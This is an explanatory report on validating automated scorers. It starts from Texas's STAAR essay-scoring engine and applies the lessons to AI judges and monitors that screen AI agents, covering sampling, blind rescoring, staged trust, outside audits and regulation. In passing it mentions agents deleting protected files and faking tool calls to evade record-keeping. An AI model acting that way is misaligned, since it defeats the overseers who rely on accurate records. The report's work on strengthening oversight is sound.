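The first round produced a spike in zeros on the essay question. The agency blamed other causes, including the large number of pupils retaking the exam. The redesign had also changed the essays and their scoring guide some months before the engine was introduced. People scored all the written answers in spring 2023, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from a regional service centre for schools. Zeros were already common by then. In Houston, 54% of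 fourth graders scored zero in 2023, compared with about 5% in 2021, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024). The engine cannot have caused that increase, though it may have added some zeros later.

The Texas Education Agency's response did little to settle the dispute. Its letter to school districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), offered their testing coordinators appointments to view the essays that had scored zero, but the coordinators could not ask about the scoring or request a rescore there.

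The letter also told districts that people score the essays the engine marks as very short or mostly copied. In spring 2024, however, software gave zeros to about 10% of essays without human review, mostly because they had eight or fewer words or copied at least 80% of their text from the test. Many of those zeros were surely right.

### Reading the 2026 figures

Districts can ask for a human reader to rescore a test. Menchaca (2026) reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 in the Texas Tribune story *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to districts learning that they could and should ask. The growth is therefore weak evidence that the scoring got worse.

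In 2026 the readers raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those they were asked to review. KSAT's version of the same story also says that fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests changed. Both figures are true because their denominators differ. More than 3.2 million pupils took a reading test, so 13,300 raised scores is about 0.42% of tests. The share of written answers that changed could be as low as 0.14% if each test still had three of them, as in 2024.

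Neither figure is the engine's error rate. Schools picked tests for rescoring whose scores they expected to rise, so the 21% doesn't apply to the other tests. The smaller figure would be the error rate only if every test that nobody rescored had been scored correctly.

Suppose a state has 100,000 tests, schools appeal 2,000 of them, and 400 scores rise. Then 20% of appeals succeed, and 0.4% of all scores change. Those same figures could mean that perhaps 500 tests had scores that were too low, if the schools read every essay carefully and found nearly all the mistakes, or perhaps 15,000, if they read only a few essays.

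The figures also leave out every score that was too high. Schools have no reason to appeal those scores. Even if they did, a review can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and the Region 13 guide.

Comparing success rates over time has the same problem. In July 2025, with some reviews unfinished, 28% of that year's requests had led to a higher score. The fall to 21% in 2026 might mean that scoring had improved, or that districts had run out of their strongest cases as they tripled their requests.

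These corrections are easy to confuse with a separate set. In September 2026, about 27,200 pupils gained credit for "text entry" answers, in which they type a number, a word or a short phrase. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* reports that the scoring engine had graded none of these answers. The credit came from an annual review in which experts look for answers that the original rules wrongly rejected, such as "ferst" for "first". Adding the 27,200 to the 13,300 would triple the count and attribute another system's mistakes to the engine.

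### Who first scored the corrected answers

Of the scores corrected in 2026, people had given 42% and the engine 58%. If people scored 28% of written answers that year, as they did in spring 2024, their scores were corrected at almost twice the rate of the engine's. A defender of the engine could cite this as evidence that it is more accurate than people.

That would be unfair to the human scorers, because they get harder cases. In spring 2024 they scored about 942,000 essays. About 56% of those were sent to them because the engine had low confidence in its score, and another 13% because something about the essay was unusual. The other 31% were a random sample. The low-confidence essays often fall on the border between two scores, where a second reader is most likely to disagree with the first.

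The comparison also leaves out what share of the tests that districts submitted had first been scored by people. If that share was 42%, the two groups had the same success rate. The agency could publish the share, but that wouldn't remove the effect of the harder cases. A fair comparison needs essays scored by both a person and the engine, and a new reader who judges the two scores without knowing which is which.

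### How much readers disagree anyway

The random sample from spring 2024 comes close to this. Two human readers scored each of about 290,000 essays without seeing the engine's scores. Each reader gives up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for grammar and spelling, so an essay can get at most 10 points in total.

The two readers gave the same score for ideas on 64% of essays, averaged over the eight essay questions. The engine has two component models, one imitating each reader, and they matched their readers on 66% and 69%. The developer had used part of this sample to tune the engine, which probably helped it a little. The engine's essay scores averaged 4.26 out of 10, compared with 4.22 from people, so it wasn't harsher overall.

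A 21% success rate for appeals need not mean that the engine is faulty. If two readers disagree on 36% of essays and neither is stricter on average, the second gives the higher score on about 18%. So if a new reader rescored ordinary essays and only the increases counted, nearly a fifth of the scores might rise even if the original scoring was as good as human scoring gets. The comparison is rough, because a request covers a whole test and the reported score combines two readers' scores.

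The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted for rescoring received higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Ordinary disagreement between readers seldom produces gaps that large. The 70% is not an error rate, because districts chose which tests to submit. But they presumably chose third-grade tests much as they chose the others, so the difference between grades is a good clue about where to look for scoring errors.

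However, the problem may be a question that was too hard or a scoring standard that was too strict, rather than the engine. In 2026 no pupil in the state received full credit on the third-grade essay, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE. People score at least a quarter of the answers, so they cannot have given anyone full marks either. An engine trained to copy human scores would also copy an overly strict standard.

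### Fees, cut-offs and who appeals

A district pays $50 for each request that doesn't raise the score. At that price, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost districts about $2.6 million, or $190 for every score that rose. The fee discourages frivolous appeals, but it also makes the result depend on who can afford to ask. A Dallas principal told the News-Journal that the school's mostly low-income parents were unlikely to risk $50.

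Since December 2025 the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays for free when a pupil is one point short of the next performance level (the test has four). Its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that state law will require this from the 2027–28 school year and that the agency started early. Districts changed their appeals in response, and one told the Tribune that it now requests rescoring for pupils who are two points short.

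District results show how much depends on the choice of cases:

| District and year | Tests submitted | Share raised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, 2026 | over 5,100 | 34% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 2026, grades 3–8 | 452 | 29% |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 2026, high school | 145 | 8% |
| Somerset, 2026 | 4 | 75% |

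Somerset submitted only four tests because the automatic process had already covered most of the ones its schools had flagged. KSAT reported in a follow-up that Northside, another San Antonio district, used a statistical model to choose its cases and submitted 60 tests from one campus. Three of them reached a higher performance level. North East, also in San Antonio, looked at its pupils' scores, decided that appeals wouldn't help and submitted none.

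The automatic rescores could provide better evidence than the appeals because the essays are selected by a rule. Districts receive the old and new score for each essay, so the agency could publish a statewide summary. But it would cover only pupils just below a cut-off. Pupils who have just reached a level get no second reading, so they keep any undeserved points. If the automatic process, like the appeals, only raises scores, it will increase pass rates even when readers' disagreements are random, which makes results from 2026 harder to compare with earlier ones.

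### Choosing what to review

In a look-back review, reviewers re-examine past verdicts that people have questioned, to find and correct errors. Unlike appeals, this can show how often the source was wrong overall.

The reviewers first have to define the period and version in dispute. "The engine" in Texas is a set of separate models, at least one for each question, and the developer reprogrammed all of them with new human scores shortly after the spring 2024 tests. Reviewers would therefore learn little about the 2025 third-grade essay from the 2024 essays. For an AI judge, the version log shows which version was in use and when. If nobody kept a log, the reviewers have to treat the whole period as suspect.

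They then draw a random sample from all the verdicts in that period, including the ones nobody complained about. In Texas, 1,000 essays for each of the eight essay questions would be enough to start with. If 10% of the essays on a question had seriously wrong scores, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. Having two people read each essay would take 16,000 readings. Districts asked for four times as many rescores in 2026, but those rescores can't be used to estimate an error rate.

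The sample has to include verdicts that normal monitoring misses. The agreement figures for spring 2024 leave out essays that software scored as zero. The random sample from that spring seems to leave them out too, so nobody can tell from it how many of those zeros were wrong. A company reviewing a judge that screens AI agents has the same problem with transcripts the judge cleared.

Complaints are still worth investigating, both to help the people who made them and because they can reveal kinds of error too rare to show up in a random sample. Reviewers should keep complaints separate from the random sample when they calculate an error rate, but if a complaint reveals a pattern, they should search all the past verdicts for it. The text-entry review worked roughly this way. Experts decided which unusual answers deserved credit, and pupils received that credit whether or not their school had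 appealed.

### Rescoring the sample

The people who rescore the essays should not see the original score, who or what gave it, or whether anyone appealed. A reader who knows that a school has paid for a second opinion may look harder for a missing point. Mixing the appealed essays with the randomly chosen ones prevents this with little extra work.

When Texas districts went to court over the engine, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals observed in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) that rescoring shows whether the software and a human grader agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is true of a single new reading, but reviewers can do better by having two people score each essay separately and an expert settle large differences. They should also decide beforehand what counts as an error. On a 10-point essay, a one-point gap is usually just disagreement,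 while a four-point gap would be hard to defend.

The reviewers also need to rescore answers that people scored originally. Suppose the panel finds serious errors in 6% of the engine's scores. That would be a reason to stop using the engine if the rate for human scores were 1%, but not if it were also 6%. The reviewers should compare engine and human scores on the same essays, because people normally get the harder ones. If both differ greatly from the panel's scores in the same direction, the problem is probably the scoring standard, and replacing the engine with people would not fix it.

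### Correcting verdicts and tracing decisions

A review will find some scores that were too high and others that were too low. There are good reasons not to lower a pupil's score months later, since the pupil did nothing wrong and may have planned a year of courses around it, but those reasons don't apply to statistics. If reviewers ignore the scores that were too high, they will underestimate the error rate and conclude that the source was harsher than it was. A sensible compromise is to let individuals keep scores that were too high, count both kinds of error in any error rate, average or ranking, and publish the policy.

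For many AI judges even this compromise is too generous. An agent that deleted protected files has no claim to keep its clean record.

Correcting a score is of limited use if the decisions based on it stay the same. STAAR scores affect whether pupils take remedial classes or graduate, how much some teachers earn and what grade from A to F each school receives. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests submitted for rescoring in 2025 received higher scores, and seven pupils went from failing to passing English. One could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. The Dallas district estimated that automatic and requested rescores improved the overall ratings of five of its schools in 2026.

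A correction requested after a deadline may not change the ratings that depend on the score. According to the Region 13 guide, if a district asks for a rescore after the official window, a higher score counts for the pupil but not for the school's rating. After the text-entry review, however, the agency updated the affected ratings without requiring an appeal.

Reviewers should begin by listing every decision that relied on the disputed verdicts. For an AI judge, these might include decisions to release or reject a model, shut down an agent, or train a model on the judge's scores. Retraining a model costs far more than changing a school's grade, so a company may have to settle for testing whether the faulty scores changed the model's behaviour.

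### Who decides in the meantime

A review can take months, and the work usually can't stop. In the meantime, people can take over the judging, a second judge can check the disputed one, or the disputed judge can stay in use with its results treated as provisional.

When people are clearly more accurate, human scoring is the safest option but also the most expensive. The agency estimates that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. An organisation that has to recruit thousands of scorers quickly may also get less consistent scores. It makes more sense to use people first where the evidence of a problem is strongest or where a mistake would do the most damage.

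A second automated judge is cheaper than human review but may repeat the first judge's errors. If both were trained on the same human scores, for example, both would reproduce any faults in those scores. The second judge is more useful for choosing which cases people review than for deciding those cases.

Provisional results let people act while errors can still be corrected. High school STAAR scores for 2026 came out in June but stayed preliminary until July so that districts could request rescores, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026). Preliminary scores can still do harm, however. The News-Journal describes pupils who spent weeks believing they had failed. Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as replacing an elected school board, should wait for the review, but a school can give a pupil extra reading help straight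 away and stop if the score rises.

### Suspension or continued use

Critics of the Texas engine can point out that the state can replace a district's elected board if one of its schools has low results for several years. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state took over four districts in a matter of months. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, warns that even small scoring differences can decide whether a district faces intervention. DeMatthews doesn't regard the rescores as decisive evidence against the engine, and is more worried that people will stop checking it. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have banned automated scoring unless an independent evaluator certified it, which would have put the burden of proof on the agency.

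In court, the burden was reversed. Several districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the new scores, and a trial court blocked the ratings. The appeals court lifted the ban in July 2025, noting that the state's experts had testified in detail while the districts had offered anecdotes but no expert evidence. The districts had asked for data on rescoring requests and essay scores, but the appeals court considered the request too broad. The public went without ratings for ten months, and the case ended without anyone rescoring a random sample.

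The agency has a strong practical case for continuing to use the engine. The 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers across all subjects, and the law required results within 21 days. The agency also says that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer if the engine fails to match human scoring. This safeguard is sensible, but it can't detect a fault that the engine shares with the human scorers.

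On balance, the evidence doesn't justify suspending the engine entirely. In 2024 it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, so switching to people would cost a lot and might not improve the scores. Third-grade essays need a separate decision. If third grade is still about the size it was in 2024, having people score all its essays would add about 250,000 essays to their work, an increase of 9% over the written answers they read that year. The state could afford that, but it should first blindly rescore 1,000 essays from each disputed year, because people may be applying the same faulty standard.

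If a disputed monitor is the only safeguard against serious harm, suspending it without a replacement leaves the company's agents unwatched. The company should usually keep the monitor running, have people confirm its flags, and read more of the transcripts it clears. It makes more sense to suspend a judge's ability to trigger punishments automatically, since people can take over that step while the judge continues to select cases for them.

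### Restoring trust in stages

A repaired source should regain its authority gradually. At first it can score cases without affecting any decision, as a new judge does when run in parallel. Once people have checked enough of its verdicts, it can take over some decisions.

The number of checks needed comes from a simple calculation. If a source makes errors at a rate p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 95% confidence limit, the reviewers find the p at which this chance is 5%:

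(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 cases with no errors support the claim that the error rate is under 1%. As a check, 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049.

A company restoring its screening judge might use stages like these, with stricter limits if mistakes are more dangerous:

| Who decides | Clean random cases needed to move on | Error rate supported |
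|---|---:|---:|
| People decide every case, and the judge's verdicts have no effect | 60 | under 5% |
| The judge clears cases, and people confirm every flag | 300 | under 1% |
| The judge decides, and people check a random sample each month | 3,000, to reduce the checks | under 0.1% |

With one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so 300 cases support only "under 1.6%", and the company would need about 475 to support "under 1%". The company must not keep restarting the test until it gets a run with no errors, because a judge with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

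An error rate "under 1%" can also leave many errors. If people check 300 random transcripts from the 9,330 that the judge in the worked example cleared and find no violations, up to 93 of the 9,330 could still contain one. That is about half as many as the 180 violations the judge caught. Likewise, if 300 of the automatic zeros from spring 2024 all turned out to be right, the 1% limit would still allow about 3,200 wrong ones. In both cases the reviewers need a bigger sample or a different test, such as planted violations.

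Essays also need a narrower definition of error, because no scorer will match a panel exactly 300 times in a row. The 3 ÷ n rule works for large errors, such as a gap of four points. For smaller gaps, the engine should agree with the panel about as often as a trained reader does.

The company should write down the conditions for moving back a stage as well as forward, before pressure builds to restore normal service. It can also apply the stages to each task separately. Texas has separate models for each question, so people could keep scoring third-grade essays while the engine scores the tenth-grade ones.

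## Who does the validation, and what rules require

The leading AI companies do much of their own safety testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this can make a developer both a model's creator and its main assessor. If the developer tests the model with an AI judge and also validates the judge, nobody outside the company has checked either one.

Customers can end up in a similar position. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* describes an evaluation service that uses Google's Gemini as the judge. If a customer tests a product built on Gemini, one Gemini model is grading another, which creates a risk of self-preference. The documentation explains how to compare the judge's scores with human ratings, but the customer has to supply those ratings.

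### How a developer's own check can go wrong

A developer can get a flattering figure without being dishonest, because validation involves many small decisions. Suppose the company in the worked example has labels for 900 innocent transcripts and 100 violations. The judge flags 45 of the innocent transcripts and 90 of the violations, so the Rogan-Gladen correction turns the observed rate of 6.7% into a violation rate of 2.0%. The team then rereads the violations, decides that 10 of the flagged ones were borderline, and relabels them as innocent. The corrected rate drops to 0.8%.

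Changing 1% of the labels has cut the published figure by more than half. Most of that drop is spurious, because the true rate would still be about 1.8% if the team applied the same looser standard to all its traffic. The correction lowers the figure too far because violations make up 10% of the labelled sample but only 2% of the traffic, so each relabelled case counts too heavily as a false alarm. Someone with no stake in the result might also change 10 labels, but would be less likely to change them all in the same direction.

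Publishing the details helps readers assess a company's evaluation of its own systems. Rohlfs and colleagues evaluated judges that their own company runs, but their paper shows that the final precision of 49% was measured on the cases used for tuning. Readers could not have learned this from a press release that gave only the figure.

Studies that compare several developers' models can have similar gaps in validation. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the reports in OverclaimBench, including those by other Claude models, and published no comparison of its classifications with human labels.

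### What an outsider needs to repeat the check

Anyone who has the judge's raw verdicts and the reference labels can recalculate its error rates. To rerun the judge, an outsider also needs its exact version and instructions. Checking whether the labels are right takes the most access, because someone has to read the transcripts.

| Material | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| The judge's version and settings | Whether the company validated the judge it now uses |
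| Instructions and scoring guide | Whether the judge and the human labellers applied the same standard |
| Raw verdicts, including unreadable ones | The error rates, and what the software did when it could not read a verdict |
| The labelled sample, and how the team chose it | Whether the labels are right and the cases resemble real traffic |
| Work records | Whether the verdicts match what the agents did |

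Developers will probably be most reluctant to share work records, which can contain customers' data and trade secrets. But a judge can make mistakes without them, as Google found while testing a plugin that lets coding agents operate its cloud services. At first, its judge read only the agents' final answers. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge failed three runs that had met the criteria, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese report on lessons Google published in October 2026. For example, an agent might check a command's syntax before running it, as the criteria required, but not mention this in its answer.

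Even a list of tool calls in time order may not give a reviewer enough information. In another of Google's tests, an agent searched the documentation without following its instructions for the search. The software had loaded the instructions in parallel with the search, so the model received them one turn too late. A reviewer who saw only the order of the calls could easily have blamed the model. The agents must also be unable to edit the records, given the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident.

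The outsider should choose the cases too. If the developer picks them, an outsider who repeats the calculation mostly confirms the developer's arithmetic. The developer could reasonably run the judge while the outsider draws a random sample, has people label it, and withholds the labels until the judge has given its verdicts. The outsider could then publish the table of verdicts against labels but keep the transcripts private, which protects customers and stops anyone from training a judge on the test.

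NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, wants auditors to publish their methods and their criteria for independence so that other people can evaluate the audit.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

Google also published general advice on auditing AI judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

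- The team has the judge score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the scoring guide is too vague.
- It compares the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa.
- It uses several judges. Separate judges can each score one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models should score each output.

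The first two parts fit the evidence well, as long as steady scores aren't assumed to be correct. The third needs more caution. Google suggests that comparing two models can help a team spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. A sudden drop in agreement is a good reason to investigate, but steady agreement is much weaker evidence that the evaluations are still sound, because the models may share errors.

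As Lagonsin describes it, the method is for teams checking their own judges and has no role for an outside validator. In its lessons from the plugin, Google recommends revalidating with a "golden set" of tasks for which experts have written down the expected behaviour. It also recommends repeated testing, because updates to the model, its tools or the surrounding software can change the results.

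### The rules in December 2026

None of the rules below yet requires a US company to have an outsider validate its AI judge, though several come close.

| | Status | Covers AI judges or reporters? | Independent validator? | Revalidation after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 | Indirectly, if a company monitors its models with AI judges | Yes | Not specified |
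| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary guidance, published as a draft | Judges that mark benchmark answers | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Law, with the relevant duties delayed | Only in high-risk uses, such as marking exams | Usually not required | Yes, if the change is substantial |
| US evidence Rule 707 | Proposed and stalled | If a party offers the output at trial without an expert | A factor for the court | Not specified, but the court would ask whether the tests resembled the case |

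**The White House accord.** On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor the models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved. Companies such as OpenAI use AI models to monitor their agents, so an auditor can hardly assess the monitoring without asking how often the monitoring models are wrong.

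The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes, so one company's audit may be far more thorough than another's.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the tight deadlines that the White House announced on December 3. The companies are to hire their external auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against. The board committees are also supposed to meet by January 31 to review compliance. The standards would be a natural place to require companies to measure their monitors' sensitivity and remeasure it whenever the model or its instructions change.

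The US government also examines models itself. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most advanced models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the evaluation framework it had reviewed with the companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. Without the framework or the reports, outsiders have little chance of checking any AI judges that the government uses.

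**Benchmark guidance.** CAISI, part of NIST, drafted a guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on it until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the aim as developing consistent practices that make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The guide matters for AI judges because they mark many such benchmarks. It is less relevant to screeners and reporters because the draft focuses on measuring what models can do. Commenters from Princeton University urged NIST to widen that scope and to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy, though this concerns the models being tested more than the judges.

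**Bank guidance.** In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on validating models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that screens a bank's transcripts. It does still cover non-generative AI, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so a bank would find more guidance for an older kind of scoring engine, like the one in Texas, than for a chatbot used as a judge. The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools still fall under the general risk-management expectations for banks. The regulators also plan to ask for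 information about banks' use of AI.

**The EU AI Act** sets duties according to what an AI system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating students' learning, so the Act would cover an essay-scoring engine in Europe but usually not an AI judge that screens coding agents. Developers of high-risk systems must declare the systems' accuracy, monitor them in use, and repeat the formal assessment after a substantial modification. For most of the listed uses, including education, developers can do that assessment themselves. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers voted that year to postpone them to December 2027.

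**Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707** contains the best set of questions about an AI judge or reporter, although it is the furthest from taking effect. It would apply when a party offers AI output at trial without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. For example, if a company had a technician present an AI judge's verdict to prove that a contractor's agent stole files, the company would have to show that the verdict came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts.

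People who commented on the first draft disagreed about whether good validation results could replace an expert. Some wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee's draft note suggests that judges ask:

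- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it

These questions cover much of what an outsider needs. Relying on an old validation would also be risky under them, because tests of last year's version may not be similar enough to the case at hand.

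In May 2026, the committee decided not to release the revised draft for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In October, the committee consulted expert panels, which struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary software use, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

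### How financial auditors check their own tools

Financial auditing has had independent checks and binding standards for much longer, so it offers some evidence of what these achieve. Auditors increasingly use software to search a client's accounts for unusual transactions, and a UK quality standard requires firms to set objectives for choosing, maintaining and using such tools properly. In its *Thematic Review* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees UK auditors, examined how the six largest firms certify these tools.

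All six firms had processes for testing tools before using them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations when they certified it. Some older tools had never been formally certified because they were already in use when the firms introduced certification.

The firms did less validation once a tool was in use. None formally measured whether its tools improved audits. They mostly tracked how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. The equivalent for an AI judge would be counting the transcripts it has read without measuring how many violations it missed.

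Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required it. Two firms had owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One required recertification at least every three years, even if nothing had changed.

Relying on the owner would work much worse for an AI judge, because a supplier can change a hosted model without telling anyone, whereas an audit firm's tool owner usually helps approve changes. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, a hosted judge would change about three times in three years. A company with a hosted judge therefore needs frequent anchor checks as well as a fixed date for full revalidation.

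The FRC's findings describe practice in 2024 and may be out of date. They are based on the firms' own answers, internal documents and a small sample of tools. The firms were already planning to adapt their certification for AI, but they had put some AI tools into use before doing so. The review's web version was also produced by an AI tool, which converted it from a PDF, and nobody checked the result. The FRC warns readers about this and refers them to the original.

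The auditors were independent of their clients, but this did not ensure that anyone independent had checked the auditors' tools. If an AI company's new external auditor uses its own AI judges, those judges may also lack an independent check.

### Cost, expertise and shared models

Outside validation is expensive, mainly because people have to label cases, but an outsider doesn't need to repeat all of the developer's work. Rereading 300 randomly chosen cases would take 120 to 180 hours at the pace of the voice-agent evaluators. Finding no serious mistakes in the developer's labels for those cases would support a label error rate below 1%. Free software such as the harness from Dev and colleagues can generate many of the other test cases, although people still have to check them.

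Validation can also save labour, as it did for MagicSchool's analysts. An organisation that can't validate every judge should start with those whose verdicts have serious consequences, such as blocking a release or shutting down an agent.

A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix. NTIA cites a large AI company's observation that talent is concentrated inside private AI labs, and warns that nondisclosure agreements can stop outside testers from sharing what they learn. The White House accord has now given six companies the same deadline for hiring an auditor. NTIA has suggested that auditors may need a certification process. Certification would also make it harder for a company to pass off a friendly consultant as independent.

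In the meantime, companies could combine inside and outside staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says internal auditors could check the validity of evaluations, among other things, and one of its options is an internal head of audit who works with external specialists. The internal staff would have access to confidential records, but the company would still pay them, so outsiders should choose the sample and control the labels. Much of that work doesn't require experience building AI models. A statistician can design the sample, and security engineers can label the transcripts. The contract should let the outsiders publish the error rates even if the transcripts stay secret.

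Auditors will probably use AI to read the transcripts, for the same reason developers do. If the auditor's model makes the same mistakes as the developer's judge, the audit will confirm those mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several near-identical judges from outvoting one that disagrees, but it can't reveal an error that every judge makes. Two judges' outputs may also be highly correlated because both are usually right, so an auditor has to measure how much their errors overlap.

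The auditor should therefore have its staff read the cases where its model and the developer's judge disagree, and a random sample of the cases that both cleared.
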